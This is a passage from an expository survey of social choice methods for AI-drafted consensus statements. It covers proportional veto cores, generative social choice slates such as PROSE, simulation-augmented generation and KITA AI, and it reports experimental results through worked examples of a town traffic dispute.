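A proportional veto can also keep the wrong option. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with as few as four residents and five drafts. Three residents find each of the first four drafts acceptable, and the remaining resident, a different one each time, ranks it last. All four rank the fifth draft second to last, and none of them finds it acceptable. Each resident alone can block one draft, so the first four are blocked and only the fifth survives.

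Dong and colleagues repair this by also asking people which drafts they find acceptable and not letting anyone help block a draft they accept. A group's blocking power becomes its size divided by the number of people who accept the draft, so unpopular drafts are easier to block. In a town of 100, a group of 10 can always rule out about 11% of the options (10/90), close to its share of the population. Every surviving draft has the approval of at least half the voters. In the example with four residents, no draft survives, which means the group has not yet found common ground.

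Human annotators ranked the answers in 319 sets of AI-written answers to ethical questions. In 52 of the sets, a version of the core without this second change let through an answer that fewer than half of the annotators accepted. In 50 of the sets, requiring only majority approval let through an answer that a minority could have blocked under the proportional rule.

Protecting minorities can also leave everyone else much worse off. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-ApprovalVeto*, treat voters and options as points in space and measure how badly a voter does by their distance from the winner. In the rules they study, each voter has *k* approval votes for their favourite options and *k* vetoes. With *k* = 1, the total distance from voters to the winner is at most 3 times the total for the best option, and no rule without randomness can guarantee a lower limit. When *k* equals the number of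 options, *m*, the rule picks from the core, and the limit rises to 2*m* − 1, or 31 times for the 16 drafts in a Habermas Machine election. These are worst cases, and values of *k* in between give minorities partial protection with a lower limit. Surprisingly, the limit for the worst-off voter's distance is 3 times for every *k*, so extra vetoes don't improve that guarantee. Kizilkaya and Kempe leave this discrepancy open.

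### When the model's habits set the weights

A language model can write endless drafts, so giving each an equal weight no longer makes sense. Chooi and colleagues instead weight a set of drafts by the probability that the model writes one of them. This changes who can block what. Here is the 55/45 town again, with the same preferences and different models:

| How often the model writes each option | What survives |
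|---|---|
| Equally often | The limits |
| Ban 50%, limits 30%, no change 20% | The ban |
| No change 60%, ban 20%, limits 20% | No change |

In the second row, the 45 prefer drafts with a combined weight of 0.50 to the ban, but they need more than 0.55 to block it. The 55 can block the limits because the ban's weight of 0.50 is more than the 0.45 they need. In the third row, 55 of 100 residents rank the only unblocked draft last. The ban wins if the model writes it more than 45% of the time, and no change wins if the model writes it more than 55% of the time. If neither happens, the limits win. How often the model writes each proposal therefore affects what counts as common ground.

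Repetition has the same effect on a list of equally weighted drafts. If the model adds one reworded copy of the ban, the limits drop out and the ban survives. The Schulze rule doesn't have this weakness, which is why Tessler and colleagues chose it. Chooi and colleagues answer with a case in which ignoring repetition does harm. A model writes 99 neutral statements, which the voters regard as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. A slight majority prefers the insult. The Schulze rule in effect treats the 99 as a single option, so the insult wins. Under the core, the insult has a weight of only 1%, and any group with more than 1% of the voters can block it. Which rule is better depends on whether the model writes something often because it is reasonable or merely because the model tends to produce it.

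### Finding a draft that survives

With unlimited drafts, ε has to be above zero. Otherwise there may always be a slightly better draft that everyone prefers, and no draft survives. With a positive ε, the surviving drafts always have a combined weight of at least ε. A draft's critical ε is the smallest ε at which it survives, and it measures how far the draft falls short of common ground. In the 55/45 town with equal weights, the critical ε is 0 for the limits, about 0.12 for the ban (2/3 + 0.45 − 1) and about 0.22 for no change.

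Chooi and colleagues find a suitable draft in three steps.

1. The model writes a large number of drafts.
2. The system picks a voter at random and deletes the draft that this voter likes least.
3. It repeats the second step with new random voters until one draft is left.

No group of these voters can block the last draft. To block it, they would need a large enough set of drafts that they all prefer to it. Each member deleted a draft while the last one was still on the list, so each deleted something they liked less. None of the deleted drafts can therefore be in the preferred set, and one deletion per member leaves that set too small. If the samples of drafts and voters are large enough, the same holds approximately for the whole population and for everything the model might write.

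The number of drafts needed grows roughly as 1/ε² and doesn't depend on the size of the town. For ε = 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the formula gives about 10,800 drafts, and the first voter would have to find the worst of them. Voters could compare drafts two at a time instead, but that would take about 58 million comparisons in total. A real system would have to predict voters' preferences, and the guarantee would then apply to the predicted preferences.

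No method can do much better in the worst case. If a town is split evenly between two drafts, and the model writes one of them slightly more than half the time, only that one belongs to the core. Finding out which it is amounts to telling a slightly biased coin from one with the opposite bias, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. A sample of roughly 1/ε drafts will very probably contain a good one, but the system needs far more drafts to recognise it.

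### Tests on simulated voters

In practice, much smaller samples may be enough. For each of six topics, including abortion and healthcare, Chooi and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini descriptions of 100 fictional American adults and had it write one statement for each voter, then rank all 100 statements on each voter's behalf. Each voting rule saw only 20 voters and 20 statements, and the researchers evaluated its choice against the full set of voters and statements. To pick from the core, they used a rule by Ianovski and Kondratev in which all voters wear away their least-liked remaining statement at the same speed until one is left.

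On abortion, this veto rule had an average critical ε of 0.0008, compared with 0.0075 for the Borda rule, 0.0108 for the Schulze rule and 0.0865 for plurality, which counts only first choices. Plurality did worse than picking a statement at random, which scored 0.0609. The Schulze rule usually came close to the core, with a critical ε below 0.01 in three quarters of the abortion runs, but it reached about 0.14 in the worst ones. The order of the rules was the same when real people supplied the rankings, including participants in the Habermas Machine experiments.

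The researchers also had a model write a new statement instead of choosing an existing one. With the 20 statements and the voters' rankings to work from, it did better than the Schulze rule on abortion and policing and worse on the other four topics. They then repeated the test with voters who were all progressive or all conservative. These are the average critical ε values for abortion, where lower is better:

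| Method | Mixed voters | Progressive voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0013 |
| Model given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.0185 | 0.2775 |
| Model given 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.0095 | 0.2313 |
| Model given statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0055 | 0.1980 |
| Model given statements and voter descriptions | 0.0030 | 0.0058 | 0.1065 |

A critical ε of 0.28 is very poor. It could mean, for instance, that 80% of the voters all prefer the same 48% of the statements to the one the model wrote. The result is poor partly because the instructions asked for a middle ground between diverse perspectives, although the conservative voters shared much the same one. But the progressive voters were just as uniform, and the same instructions worked fairly well for them. The model's middle position on abortion was evidently much closer to theirs. On healthcare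 there was no such gap, and even the model that was given only the topic scored 0.005 with conservatives.

One model invented both the statements and the rankings, so the exact figures may not hold for real people. The comparison still favours applying a fixed rule to voters' rankings over giving a model the same rankings and asking it for a consensus.

### Who should choose the weights

Treating all possible texts as equally likely doesn't work, even though it sounds neutral. Chooi and colleagues give the example of 100 voters choosing a number between 0 and 1, where 99 care only about 0 and one cares only about 1. Because there are infinitely many numbers in between, the two that matter have no weight.

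One of the three better sources they consider is a model that the voters accept as neutral, perhaps one without the later training that seems to push models away from the political centre. The conservative voters' results show how much would depend on that neutrality.

The weights can also come from the population itself. The system draws a resident at random and has the model write from that person's point of view, as in the simulated tests. This makes the weights follow the town's opinions, but it can also bring back majority rule. If each resident in the 55/45 town contributes their favourite option, the ban has a weight of 55% and no change has 45%, and only the ban survives. The limits win if 11 of every 55 ban supporters propose them instead. In the tests, the instructions told the model to reflect each voter's values and also to look for common ground, so their wording also affected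 the weights.

The third source is the strength of people's preferences. Each resident's scores are scaled to add up to 1, and an option's weight is its average score. In the 55/45 town, this gives the ban 34%, the limits 33% and no change 32%, and the limits survive. Blocking an option that people value highly then takes a larger group. But the scaling brings back the problem of comparing one person's scores with another's.

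The same preferences can produce any of the three traffic plans, depending on the weights, so choosing the weights is a political decision, even if it looks technical. A council could let residents approve the model and its instructions before anyone submits an opinion. This would make it harder for whoever runs the system to adjust the weights to get the plan they want.

### Building fairness into each word

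All these methods choose among finished drafts. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that this places no limits on what the model emphasises in those drafts. They instead apply a fairness rule while the model is generating the text.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Blair and Larson represent each person by a copy of the model prompted with that person's opinion. After "The council should", the copy for a supporter of the ban might give "close" a probability of 0.6 and "test" 0.3, while the copy for an opponent gives them 0.05 and 0.25. "Test" ranks higher under an egalitarian rule because its lowest probability is 0.25, compared with 0.05 for "close". A person's score for a whole statement is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities their copy gives to its tokens, and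 the aim is to find the statement whose lowest score from any person is as high as possible.

Picking the safest word every time tends to produce noncommittal text. A sentence may need a contentious word early on and a qualification later. One method therefore looks several tokens ahead before choosing the next one. Another, called beam search, keeps a few promising beginnings, extends each, and discards all but the best.

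They prove no guarantee for a single statement, but they do prove one for a lottery over statements if the Nash rule sets the probabilities from everyone's expected scores. With only its proportional share of the probability, no group could then make some of its members better off and none worse off. In the 55/45 town, using the residents' original scores, adopting the favourite of one randomly drawn resident passes this test. This is fair before the draw, but afterwards one side has its worst outcome, so it is odd to call the result a consensus. Computing the lottery also requires a list of every possible statement. Even two choices for each of 50 tokens give about 10¹⁵ statements, so in practice the guarantee covers only a small selection.

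Blair and Larson tested the search methods on three questions from the Habermas Machine data, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They measured how unpredictable each statement was for the copy of the model it suited least, on a scale where 1 means fully predictable. Beam search averaged 2.87 and looking ahead averaged 4.18. The best of four ordinary drafts scored 6.35, a version of the Habermas Machine running on Llama scored 9.67, and the original machine's statements scored 15.69.

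This is weak evidence of fairness, because the search methods optimised the same score that the comparison used. The original statements also came from another model, and Llama may have given them worse scores only because their style was unfamiliar. In a further experiment, a different small model, Gemma 2 9B, wrote the statements. When Gemma also scored them, the best of 50 ordinary drafts slightly beat beam search (7.43 against 7.84, where lower is better). When Llama scored them, even the best of five drafts beat beam search (7.67 against 10.16). When GPT-4.1 ranked the statements on each person's behalf, the best of 50 also came out ahead.

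No one rated the statements, but Blair and Larson compared the model's probabilities with 42 people's ratings of other statements about abortion and found a positive but fairly low correlation. Scoring by probability also favors predictable phrases. For 41 opinions on how to improve Bowling Green, Kentucky, beam search produced the best-scoring statement, a list of general needs such as affordable housing and better roads. The Habermas Machine's statement scored worst, although it was the only one to mention traffic cameras and tenants' rights. Blair and Larson advise against using the outputs as binding decisions until researchers understand the methods better, and suggest that participants treat them as one more contribution to the discussion.

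## Drafting several proposals instead of one

A statement for a whole group has to leave out or blur whatever the group disagrees about. If the council in the 55/45 town hears only that residents could accept peak-hour limits, it doesn't learn that 55 of them would rather ban cars and 45 would rather change nothing. The council may need to know this to judge how stable the compromise is and which objections to expect. A slate, a short list of statements that together represent a population, can include all three positions.

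A slate can also give councillors the wrong impression of what the town wants. This happens if one resident in a hundred wants to pave over the park and the slate gives that idea as much space as the car ban. A slate therefore needs a rule for which opinions to include and how much space to give each. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) notes that work on this problem has been almost exclusively academic, so the evidence comes mainly from surveys and simulations, not from governments that have used a slate.

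### Which groups earn a statement

Fish and colleagues call their approach generative social choice. They first prove what a procedure guarantees if a language model answers the discriminative and generative queries perfectly, meaning that it always predicts a person's utility correctly and writes the best possible statement for a group. They then measure how well a real model answers the queries. The proofs stay valid as models change, and a more accurate model brings the system closer to the guarantee. But no existing model answers perfectly, so the proofs alone don't guarantee that any particular slate is representative.

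The guarantee is called balanced justified representation. Suppose a slate has *k* statements for *n* people. Each person is matched to one statement, and each statement represents *n*/*k* people, rounded up or down. The slate passes if at least one such matching leaves no group with a justified complaint. A group *S* has a justified complaint if there is some possible statement α, which nobody need have written yet, and some level of utility θ such that

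- |*S*| ≥ *n*/*k*, so the group is large enough to deserve a statement,
- *u*ᵢ(α) ≥ θ for every member *i*, so they all like α at least that much, and
- *u*ᵢ(ω(*i*)) < θ for every member *i*, where ω(*i*) is the statement matched to that person.

With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. Twenty residents who all strongly support a night bus therefore have a claim to one of the statements, but a group of 15 would not, even if they all supported it just as strongly.

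A group of 20 has no valid complaint if even one member is well matched, so the other 19 could still end up with a statement they dislike. Larger blocs do better, because any 20 dissatisfied members would have a complaint of their own. In a bloc of 55 people with the same favourite, at least 36 must get a statement they like as much as that favourite.

The word "balanced" refers to the equal-sized groups in the matching. An older standard, justified representation, lets everyone count the statement they like best, even if most people choose the same one. In the 55/45 town, a slate with one statement for the ban and four for no change would meet this standard, because everyone's favourite is on it. The balanced version lets only 20 people count the ban, so its other 35 supporters would have to accept "no change" and would have a justified complaint.

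The older standard, justified representation, can still be useful for choosing among comments that people have already written. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) applies it to the comments that a platform shows first. The test used comments about campus protests from Remesh, where participants write opinions and vote on one another's. Requiring justified representation made the selection significantly more representative without lowering other measures of conversational quality.

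Some stricter standards add up a person's utility for every statement on the slate, which favours bland statements. Suppose two people share a slate of two statements. Each person has a tailored statement worth 3 to them and 0 to the other, and two vaguer statements are worth 2 to both. Each person's total is then 4 for the vague pair and 3 for the tailored pair. Balanced justified representation counts only the statement matched to each person, so it requires the tailored pair. This suits a slate meant to show what people disagree about.

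A stronger guarantee would let a large enough group complain whenever all its members preferred the same alternative to their matched statements, without requiring a common level θ. Fish and colleagues show that sometimes no slate can satisfy it. Their example has six people in two groups of three, and each group's preferences form a circle like the one in the three-way town. Any slate of three statements includes at most one statement from one of the groups, and two members of that group then prefer the same alternative.

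### Building the slate one statement at a time

The procedure that satisfies the guarantee is greedy, meaning that it makes the best available choice at each step and never goes back. For 100 people and five statements, it works like this:

1. Use the generative query to find the statement whose 20th-highest utility is as large as possible, and add it to the slate.
2. Use the discriminative query to find the 20 people who like that statement most. Match them to it and set them aside.
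3. Repeat with the remaining 80 people, then 60, 40 and 20.

In the 55/45 town, with the same three options, the procedure picks the ban twice and no change twice, in an order that depends on how it breaks ties. That leaves 15 supporters of the ban and five of no change. Neither side can now fill a group of 20, and the ban and no change would each leave somebody at 0. The fifth statement is therefore the peak-hour limits, which the 15 value at 6 and the five at 4. The finished slate shows two camps of similar size and a compromise between them. (A slate may repeat a statement. With a real model, the repeats would probably differ a little in wording.)

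Nobody has a justified complaint, because in any group of at least 20 people who all value some statement α at θ or more, at least one person also values a chosen statement at θ or more. When the procedure begins the first round in which it sets aside a member of the group, the whole group is still present, so α would give at least 20 people a utility of at least θ. The query returns a statement that does at least as well, and the procedure sets aside the 20 people who like it most. Each of those 20 people, including the group member, therefore values the chosen statement at θ or more.

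The proof requires a model that can read everyone's opinions at once. If it could read the opinions of only 16 of the 100 people at a time, no procedure could guarantee balanced justified representation, however many queries it made. Each query might return a statement that those 16 people love and nobody else likes. Five such statements would cover 80 people, and the other 20 would have no statement they like, even if the whole town would have been happy with a statement that no query returned.

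Real opinions are unlikely to be so awkward, because people who share one view often share others. If opinions have enough structure of this kind, Fish and colleagues prove that a variant of the procedure works with high probability even if each generative query covers only a random sample of people. The sample has to grow steeply with the number of statements, roughly as *k*⁴. It doesn't have to grow with the population, so in principle a country could use the same sample size as a large town.

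### Testing the model's answers

Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for the second part of their approach, predicting ratings. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale and ordered 86.7% of pairs of ratings correctly.

Writing was harder, because when the researchers asked GPT-4o for a statement that would please a given number of people, changing the number changed the text too little. The model could write for a group with similar views but was poor at identifying who belonged in it, so the researchers used a clustering method to form the groups. GPT-4o rated how well each person's views fitted 50 points taken from the survey responses, and the software grouped people with similar ratings. GPT-4o then wrote a statement for each of several groups, and the system kept the one with the best predicted score.

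They tested the writing on 1,000 random groups of four people, scoring each statement by the predicted rating from the group's least satisfied member. In 61.1% of the groups, a generated statement scored higher than all four statements that the members had written. Chance would give 20%. Taking the best of four generated statements raised the figure to 79%. The four people never saw the generated statements, so all the ratings were predictions, and any systematic error in them would affect the result too.

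### Five statements on abortion

In August 2024, the researchers recruited 100 US residents to match the adult population by gender and 2020 presidential vote, though the sample was younger than that population. The participants answered four open questions about abortion, summed up their position in three sentences and rated five sample statements, which took most of them around half an hour. The system turned their answers into a slate of five statements.

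Three of the statements are nearly identical. They support legal abortion and treat it as a private health care decision. One says abortion should be illegal in most cases because life begins at conception. The last rejects abortion as a form of birth control but would allow it when the mother's life is in danger and, early in pregnancy, after rape or incest. It also recommends more education to prevent unwanted pregnancies. The split roughly matches a national poll in which 63% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases.

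A new sample of 100 people then rated how well each statement captured their view. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 54 said their assigned statement captured their view "exceptionally" and 30 said "excellently". Only one person chose a rating below "well", the middle of the scale.

In this pilot, GPT-4o did nearly as well without the procedure. When the researchers gave it all the survey responses and asked for five statements, 50 people felt "exceptionally" represented and 28 "excellently". The average rating was 5.15 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 5.31 for the procedure's slate. The researchers also looked for groups with a complaint by checking each slate against the statements on the other. The largest such group had five people for the procedure's slate and nine for the simpler one, both well short of 20. However,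 a check against only five other statements can't rule out complaints based on statements that weren't among them.

The figure of 84 out of 100 reflects how well people felt represented by the statement matched to them, but it is easy to misread as agreement between them. People matched to the statement against abortion gave the three statements for legal abortion very low ratings, and someone who felt "exceptionally" represented by it hasn't accepted a law based on any of the others. A slate can score well because it contains each camp's position in that camp's own terms, even if no two people from different camps like the same sentence. In the Habermas Machine experiments, by contrast, everyone in a group judged the same text. Neither study asked people to accept a policy.

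Even a good description can leave a policy question open. The fifth statement lists cases in which abortion should be legal but doesn't say whether it should be illegal in all others. A legislator would have to decide that, and the 20 people matched to the statement might disagree.

A slate can also leave out the views of small groups. About eight of the original 100 participants preferred a sample statement that would allow abortion in the first three months and restrict it afterwards. No statement on the slate proposes this, and the eight were too few to be entitled to one. But a legislature might want to consider such a compromise, so a slate that represents opinion fairly can still be a poor list of policy options.

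### Length budgets and imperfect answers

Five statements can be too many for an issue on which people mostly agree and too few for a city's whole list of complaints. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. Its system, PROSE, divides the words equally among the participants. If 41 people share 164 words, each controls four, so five people who agree can claim a 20-word statement. The matching works as before, except that a longer statement represents more people. If nine out of ten people hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, the nine are entitled to 90% of the text.

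PROSE first looks for statements that people would rate very highly. For each of several lengths, it generates drafts and counts how many of the remaining participants would rate each one that highly. If the supporters of the most popular draft together have enough words allotted to them to cover its length, PROSE adds the draft and sets aside just enough of those supporters to cover it. If no draft has enough support, PROSE lowers the required rating and tries again.

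The researchers also worked out how far the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. Predicted ratings may be off by up to β. The generative query may find a draft with only a fraction γ of the best possible support, overestimate people's ratings by up to δ, or search only among drafts no longer than a fraction μ of the length limit. A group is then sure of being heard only if it is 1/(γμ) times as large as it would otherwise need to be. Even then, its members can all end up with statements they rate as much as 2β + δ below the level they deserve.

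For example, suppose no prediction is off by more than one point and each draft gets at least 80% of the best possible support, with no other errors. A group then has to be 25% larger to be guaranteed representation, and even then all its members may fall two points short. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure can reduce this two-point shortfall in the worst case. In simulations with random errors, the slates did much better than this.

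The theorem would be hard to apply to a real consultation. It requires a limit on the error in every prediction, and an average error of 0.93 doesn't guarantee one, because some errors may be several times as large. PROSE also tries only some of the possible lengths, to save money, whereas the version with the proven guarantee tries them all.

One test used comments from a public consultation on Polis about how to improve Bowling Green, Kentucky. The researchers picked 41 people whose suggestions overlapped and set the limit at 164 words. PROSE produced 19 short statements, including six about traffic, three about internet access and one that read "Fund arts education now." Another instance of GPT-4o, with different instructions, rated from 1 to 6 how fully each person's statement captured their opinion.

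| Method | Average rating | Share of test statements that exposed a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.54 | 5% |
| GPT-4o given everyone's comments | 3.06 | 13% |
| One statement per cluster of similar people | 2.79 | 37% |
| PROSE with five statements of any length | 2.76 | 22% |
| GPT-4o given only the topic | 2.54 | 32% |

The version with five long statements did worse than the 19 fragments, although its slates were two or three times the word limit. Five statements apparently couldn't cover so many separate concerns. PROSE also had the highest average rating on three sets of patients' reviews of medicines.

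No resident of Bowling Green rated the slate, so these results depend on GPT-4o's judgement of its own work. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by giving the judge very different instructions from those PROSE used. They also tested both sets of instructions against the real votes of 51 people. For 84% of these voters, each set gave higher average scores to comments the person had voted for than to those they had voted against. This supports using the judge to compare methods, but it is weak evidence that residents would have rated the slate 3.54.

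The repetition in the slate comes from the way PROSE adds statements. At first, a long statement on traffic may have many supporters but not quite enough at the required level. PROSE then adds a shorter one and counts some of those supporters towards it, so the long one may never get enough. One large group can then look like several small ones. A councillor could correct for this by reading the six traffic statements together, but might then merge people who want traffic cameras with people who want fewer new buildings.

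### A slate of simulated people

In *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, Milli, Berker and colleagues (2026) propose a related method for chatbots called simulation-augmented generation. They worry that when people ask a model what they ought to think, it will steer them towards a conclusion instead of helping them form their own. Their system chooses a relevant population, such as the residents of the user's country, simulates the opinions of individual members, and combines them into an answer that shows the range of views.

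Querying thousands of simulations for every question would be slow and expensive. Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, prove that a system can make do with far fewer. It first needs to simulate only a random sample of the population, of size

*n* = (1 / 2ε²) × ln(2*kN* / δ)

Here *N* is the population, *k* is the number of replies on the slate and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The tolerance ε is the extra share of the population that a group needs before the guarantee covers it. With ten replies, a 5% chance of failure and a tolerance of 4 percentage points, a town of 100,000 needs about 5,500 simulations and a world of 8 billion needs about 9,000. (The paper gives the figure of 9,000 for a tolerance of 3 points, but its formula then yields about 16,000.)

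The system then queries only ten of these simulations for each question. A model that takes less compute predicts roughly what every simulation would reply, and a selection rule picks the ten whose predicted replies best represent the whole pool. The rule gives each simulated person an equal budget. It then gradually lowers the standard for approving a reply until the supporters of some reply have enough combined budget to cover it, much as PROSE does. Larger groups are entitled to more replies. With the same tolerance, a group needs 14% of the population for one reply and 24% for two.

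The proofs assume that a person's opinion on a question and a possible reply can both be represented as directions in the same space. The closer the two directions, the more the person values the reply, on a scale from −1 to 1. They also assume that each simulation's reply stays within a fixed angle of the reply the real person would value most.

Even with perfect simulations, the guarantee for the whole population can be weak. If every member of a large group is within 20 degrees of the same reply, they all value it at 0.94 or more. The theorem for random samples then guarantees only that the slate has a reply within 80 degrees of at least one member, which may be worth as little as 0.17 to that person. Errors in the simulations and in the predicted replies weaken the guarantee further. The guarantee describes the worst case, but nobody knows how large the errors are for real people.

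Kraiczy and colleagues tested the selection rule on simulations of 310 Remesh participants and of Reddit users who gave strangers personal advice. The rule satisfied their standard of representation more often than a common clustering method or a random choice, although every method that relied on predictions or chance did worse as the slate grew. The tests measured how well ten simulations can stand in for the rest of the pool, not for the people they simulate. A slate that matches the pool will therefore misrepresent any group that the whole pool misrepresents.

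In one example, simulated people were asked whether pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethics and politics when they invest, and about 80% said yes. With four replies on the slate, a group needed 25% of the pool to be entitled to one, so the rule chose no dissenting replies. The two other methods chose some, but failed the test because they gave the majority too few replies. Leaving out the dissenters is correct under the definition, but a user who read the four replies might never learn that about a fifth of the pool disagreed.

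The proofs also cover only the slate of replies. Kraiczy and colleagues leave combining those replies into a final answer for future work, and a model that blends four or ten of them into a paragraph can bring back all the problems of writing a single statement.

### Failure to agree as a result

KITA AI, a system designed around needs that United Nations officials described, reports disagreement more directly. In *KITA AI*, Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) object that most systems in which several models debate settle their differences by majority vote or push towards one recommendation. KITA AI instead treats a debate that ends without agreement as a finding and reports what divided the two sides.

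The user describes a policy problem, and a language model proposes a list of people with a stake in it, each with a background and a set of values. The user can also supply the list. Other instances of the model then argue on behalf of these characters under fixed rules. They must state the claim and reasons for each proposal, and they must quote any argument they attack. An objection that nobody answers counts as conceded. The system represents the arguments as a network and uses it to determine which proposals have survived. Finally, it evaluates each position by several standards, such as ethical theories and the UN Sustainable Development Goals.

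For the traffic dispute, the report might show that shopkeepers and cyclists disagree about a fact, such as how many customers drive, or that they agree on the facts but want different things from the street. The council could settle a factual dispute by surveying shoppers, but not a dispute about what the street is for. With only a compromise text, it might not be able to tell which kind of dispute it faces.

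KITA AI can't show how many people hold each position, because its characters are invented. Ten characters with ten opinions might represent 1% of a town or all of it. Later steps also won't add anyone missing from the original list, such as a disabled resident who needs to drive to the pharmacy. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues stress this, and they warn that officials should not treat the output as a consultation or use the system to make decisions. They describe ways of testing it, such as rerunning a past policy debate with only the information available at the time, but publish no results and no trial with officials, so it is unknown whether such a report helps anyone make a better decision.

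### Who chooses from the slate

A proportional slate doesn't determine which statement should become policy. From the slate for the 55/45 town, the Schulze rule would pick the ban and the proportional veto core would pick the peak-hour limits, whether or not duplicate statements are counted separately. An elected council could choose any of the three distinct statements. Being represented on the slate gets a group's views heard but doesn't give it a share of the decision, so the minority could have two of the five statements and still get nothing it wanted.

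The choice of slate size can also remove an option before anybody votes. If officials ask for two statements instead of five, a group needs 50 people to have a claim to one. The greedy procedure first picks the ban and sets aside 50 of its supporters. The ban's other five supporters join the 45 opponents in the second group, and the statement that best serves the least satisfied member of that group is the peak-hour limits. "No change", the favourite of 45% of the town, never appears. Officials who wanted a new scheme could get this result without changing the model or anyone's answers, which is a good reason to fix the slate size before collecting opinions.

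Participants can at least check the slate before it reaches a decision-maker. Fish and colleagues suggest that, when the stakes are high, people should vote on one another's statements alongside the generated ones. The organisers would adopt the slate only if no large enough group had a justified complaint based on a participant's own statement. Otherwise, they could rerun the process or choose a slate from the statements people had voted on. Real votes could reveal errors in the model's predictions about a whole group. But voting takes participants much more effort than writing a paragraph, and the check doesn't restrict what a council does with the slate afterwards.

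A council could still quote only the statement it likes and call it the result of a representative process. That would be harder if the organisers published every statement in the slate with the number of people behind it. Councillors who chose the ban would then have to explain to 45 residents why they had overruled them. With a single consensus statement, the councillors might be able to deny that they had overruled anybody.

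Boehmer and colleagues likewise intend their slates to inform decisions, not automate them. They hope to extend the method to participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend public money, but they judged that GPT-4o wasn't capable enough. The model would have to invent projects that people want and estimate what each would cost. Support from a single Bowling Green resident could be enough to include the four-word statement "Fund arts education now" in a slate, but someone has to decide how much to spend and what to cut before a council can vote on it.

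## Turning common ground into a workable policy

Nearly everyone in a town might sign a statement calling for "fewer cars in the centre and better buses". Before the council can vote on it, somebody has to decide who will do what and by when, what it will cost, and who will be worse off. Each of these decisions gives some of the signers a reason to change their minds.

Suppose a plan has five such details, and 90 of 100 residents accept each one. If the same ten people object every time, 90 residents accept all five. If a different ten people object to each detail, only 50 do. If objections to the details are independent, about 59 do (0.9⁵). Support for the whole plan may be higher, because some residents will put up with a detail they dislike for the sake of the rest. But the council can't calculate that support from the popularity of each detail alone.

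### Representative drafts and usable drafts

Low and colleagues tried to measure how much support a statement loses when its wording is more specific. They took ten debates from Habermolt, where AI agents write and rank statements for their users, and produced ten statements for each debate, each in a different way. Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the statements.

The judges rated "actionability", meaning how easily a policymaker could draft from the statement, on a scale from 1 to 5. For the traffic dispute, the levels might look like this:

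1. A value or goal: "The centre should be for people."
2. A direction: "The town should cut traffic."
3. A measure with something important missing: "The council should close the station road on Saturdays."
4. A commitment that a civil servant could turn into a regulation: "From April, the council must close the station road to through traffic from ten till four every Saturday."
5. Text that reads like legislation, with named bodies, dates, exceptions and remedies.

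To measure representativeness, each judge read one user's profile and opinion and chose between the statement and a baseline, which a model had written in one go from everybody's opinions. A method's score is the share of these comparisons it won, so the baseline scores 0.50 by definition. Low and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and dropped verdicts that changed with the order. These are five of the ten methods, with the GPT judge's score first and the Claude judge's second:

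| Method | Representativeness | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank, Schulze rule picks (Habermolt's own method) | 0.62 / 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Same rankings, Bradley–Terry model picks | 0.57 / 0.88 | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| One model, told to be specific | 0.26 / 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One model, baseline instructions | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One model writes 15 candidates, agents rank them | 0.24 / 0.36 | 2.3 / 1.8 |

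Low and colleagues conclude that the two goals trade off. The GPT judge's scores fit that conclusion, with the specific statements rated by far the most usable but losing about three quarters of their comparisons. The Claude judge's scores, however, show almost no loss. It chose the specific statements over the baseline nearly as often as it chose Habermolt's own (0.87 against 0.93), and rated them almost twice as actionable.

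The other methods don't strengthen the evidence for a trade-off between representativeness and actionability. In five of them, agents or a judge chose from a pool of candidates that Habermolt's normal process hadn't produced. Both judges scored all five below the baseline on representativeness, but none averaged more than 2.3 for actionability. The evidence for a trade-off is therefore limited to one judge's scores for one set of instructions, over ten debates. No user or policymaker rated the statements.

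Habermolt's winning statements were still strikingly vague, even though the platform instructs its agents to write "specific and actionable" statements and rank vague ones low. Perhaps the pull towards wording that everyone can accept is stronger than such an instruction. Or the instruction may have been too weak, since the prompt behind the specific statements also called for named institutions and details of who does what by when.

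As a remedy, Low and colleagues suggest letting the agents pick a winner and then having a model rewrite it with the details filled in, but they didn't test this. Nobody would have ranked the rewritten text, and people are likely to object to the details, so they would need to be asked again.

### Popular parts that don't fit together

A policy can be impossible to carry out even when a majority supports each part of it. For example, three citizens might have a government that has a balanced budget today and can't count on growth to pay for anything new.

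| | More spending? | Higher taxes? | Balanced budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second citizen | Yes | No | No |
| Third citizen | No | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | No | Yes |

Each citizen has a coherent position, but when each question is counted separately, the majority wants more spending, no tax rise and no deficit, which nobody can deliver together. A drafting model could easily combine these answers into a fluent paragraph, and a reader might not notice the contradiction until somebody tried to write the budget.

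List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating sets of judgments* that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a procedure accepts any consistent set of opinions, counts everyone equally, and settles every question by the same method, using only people's answers to that question. If the questions are logically linked in certain simple ways, no such procedure can always return a complete and consistent set of answers.

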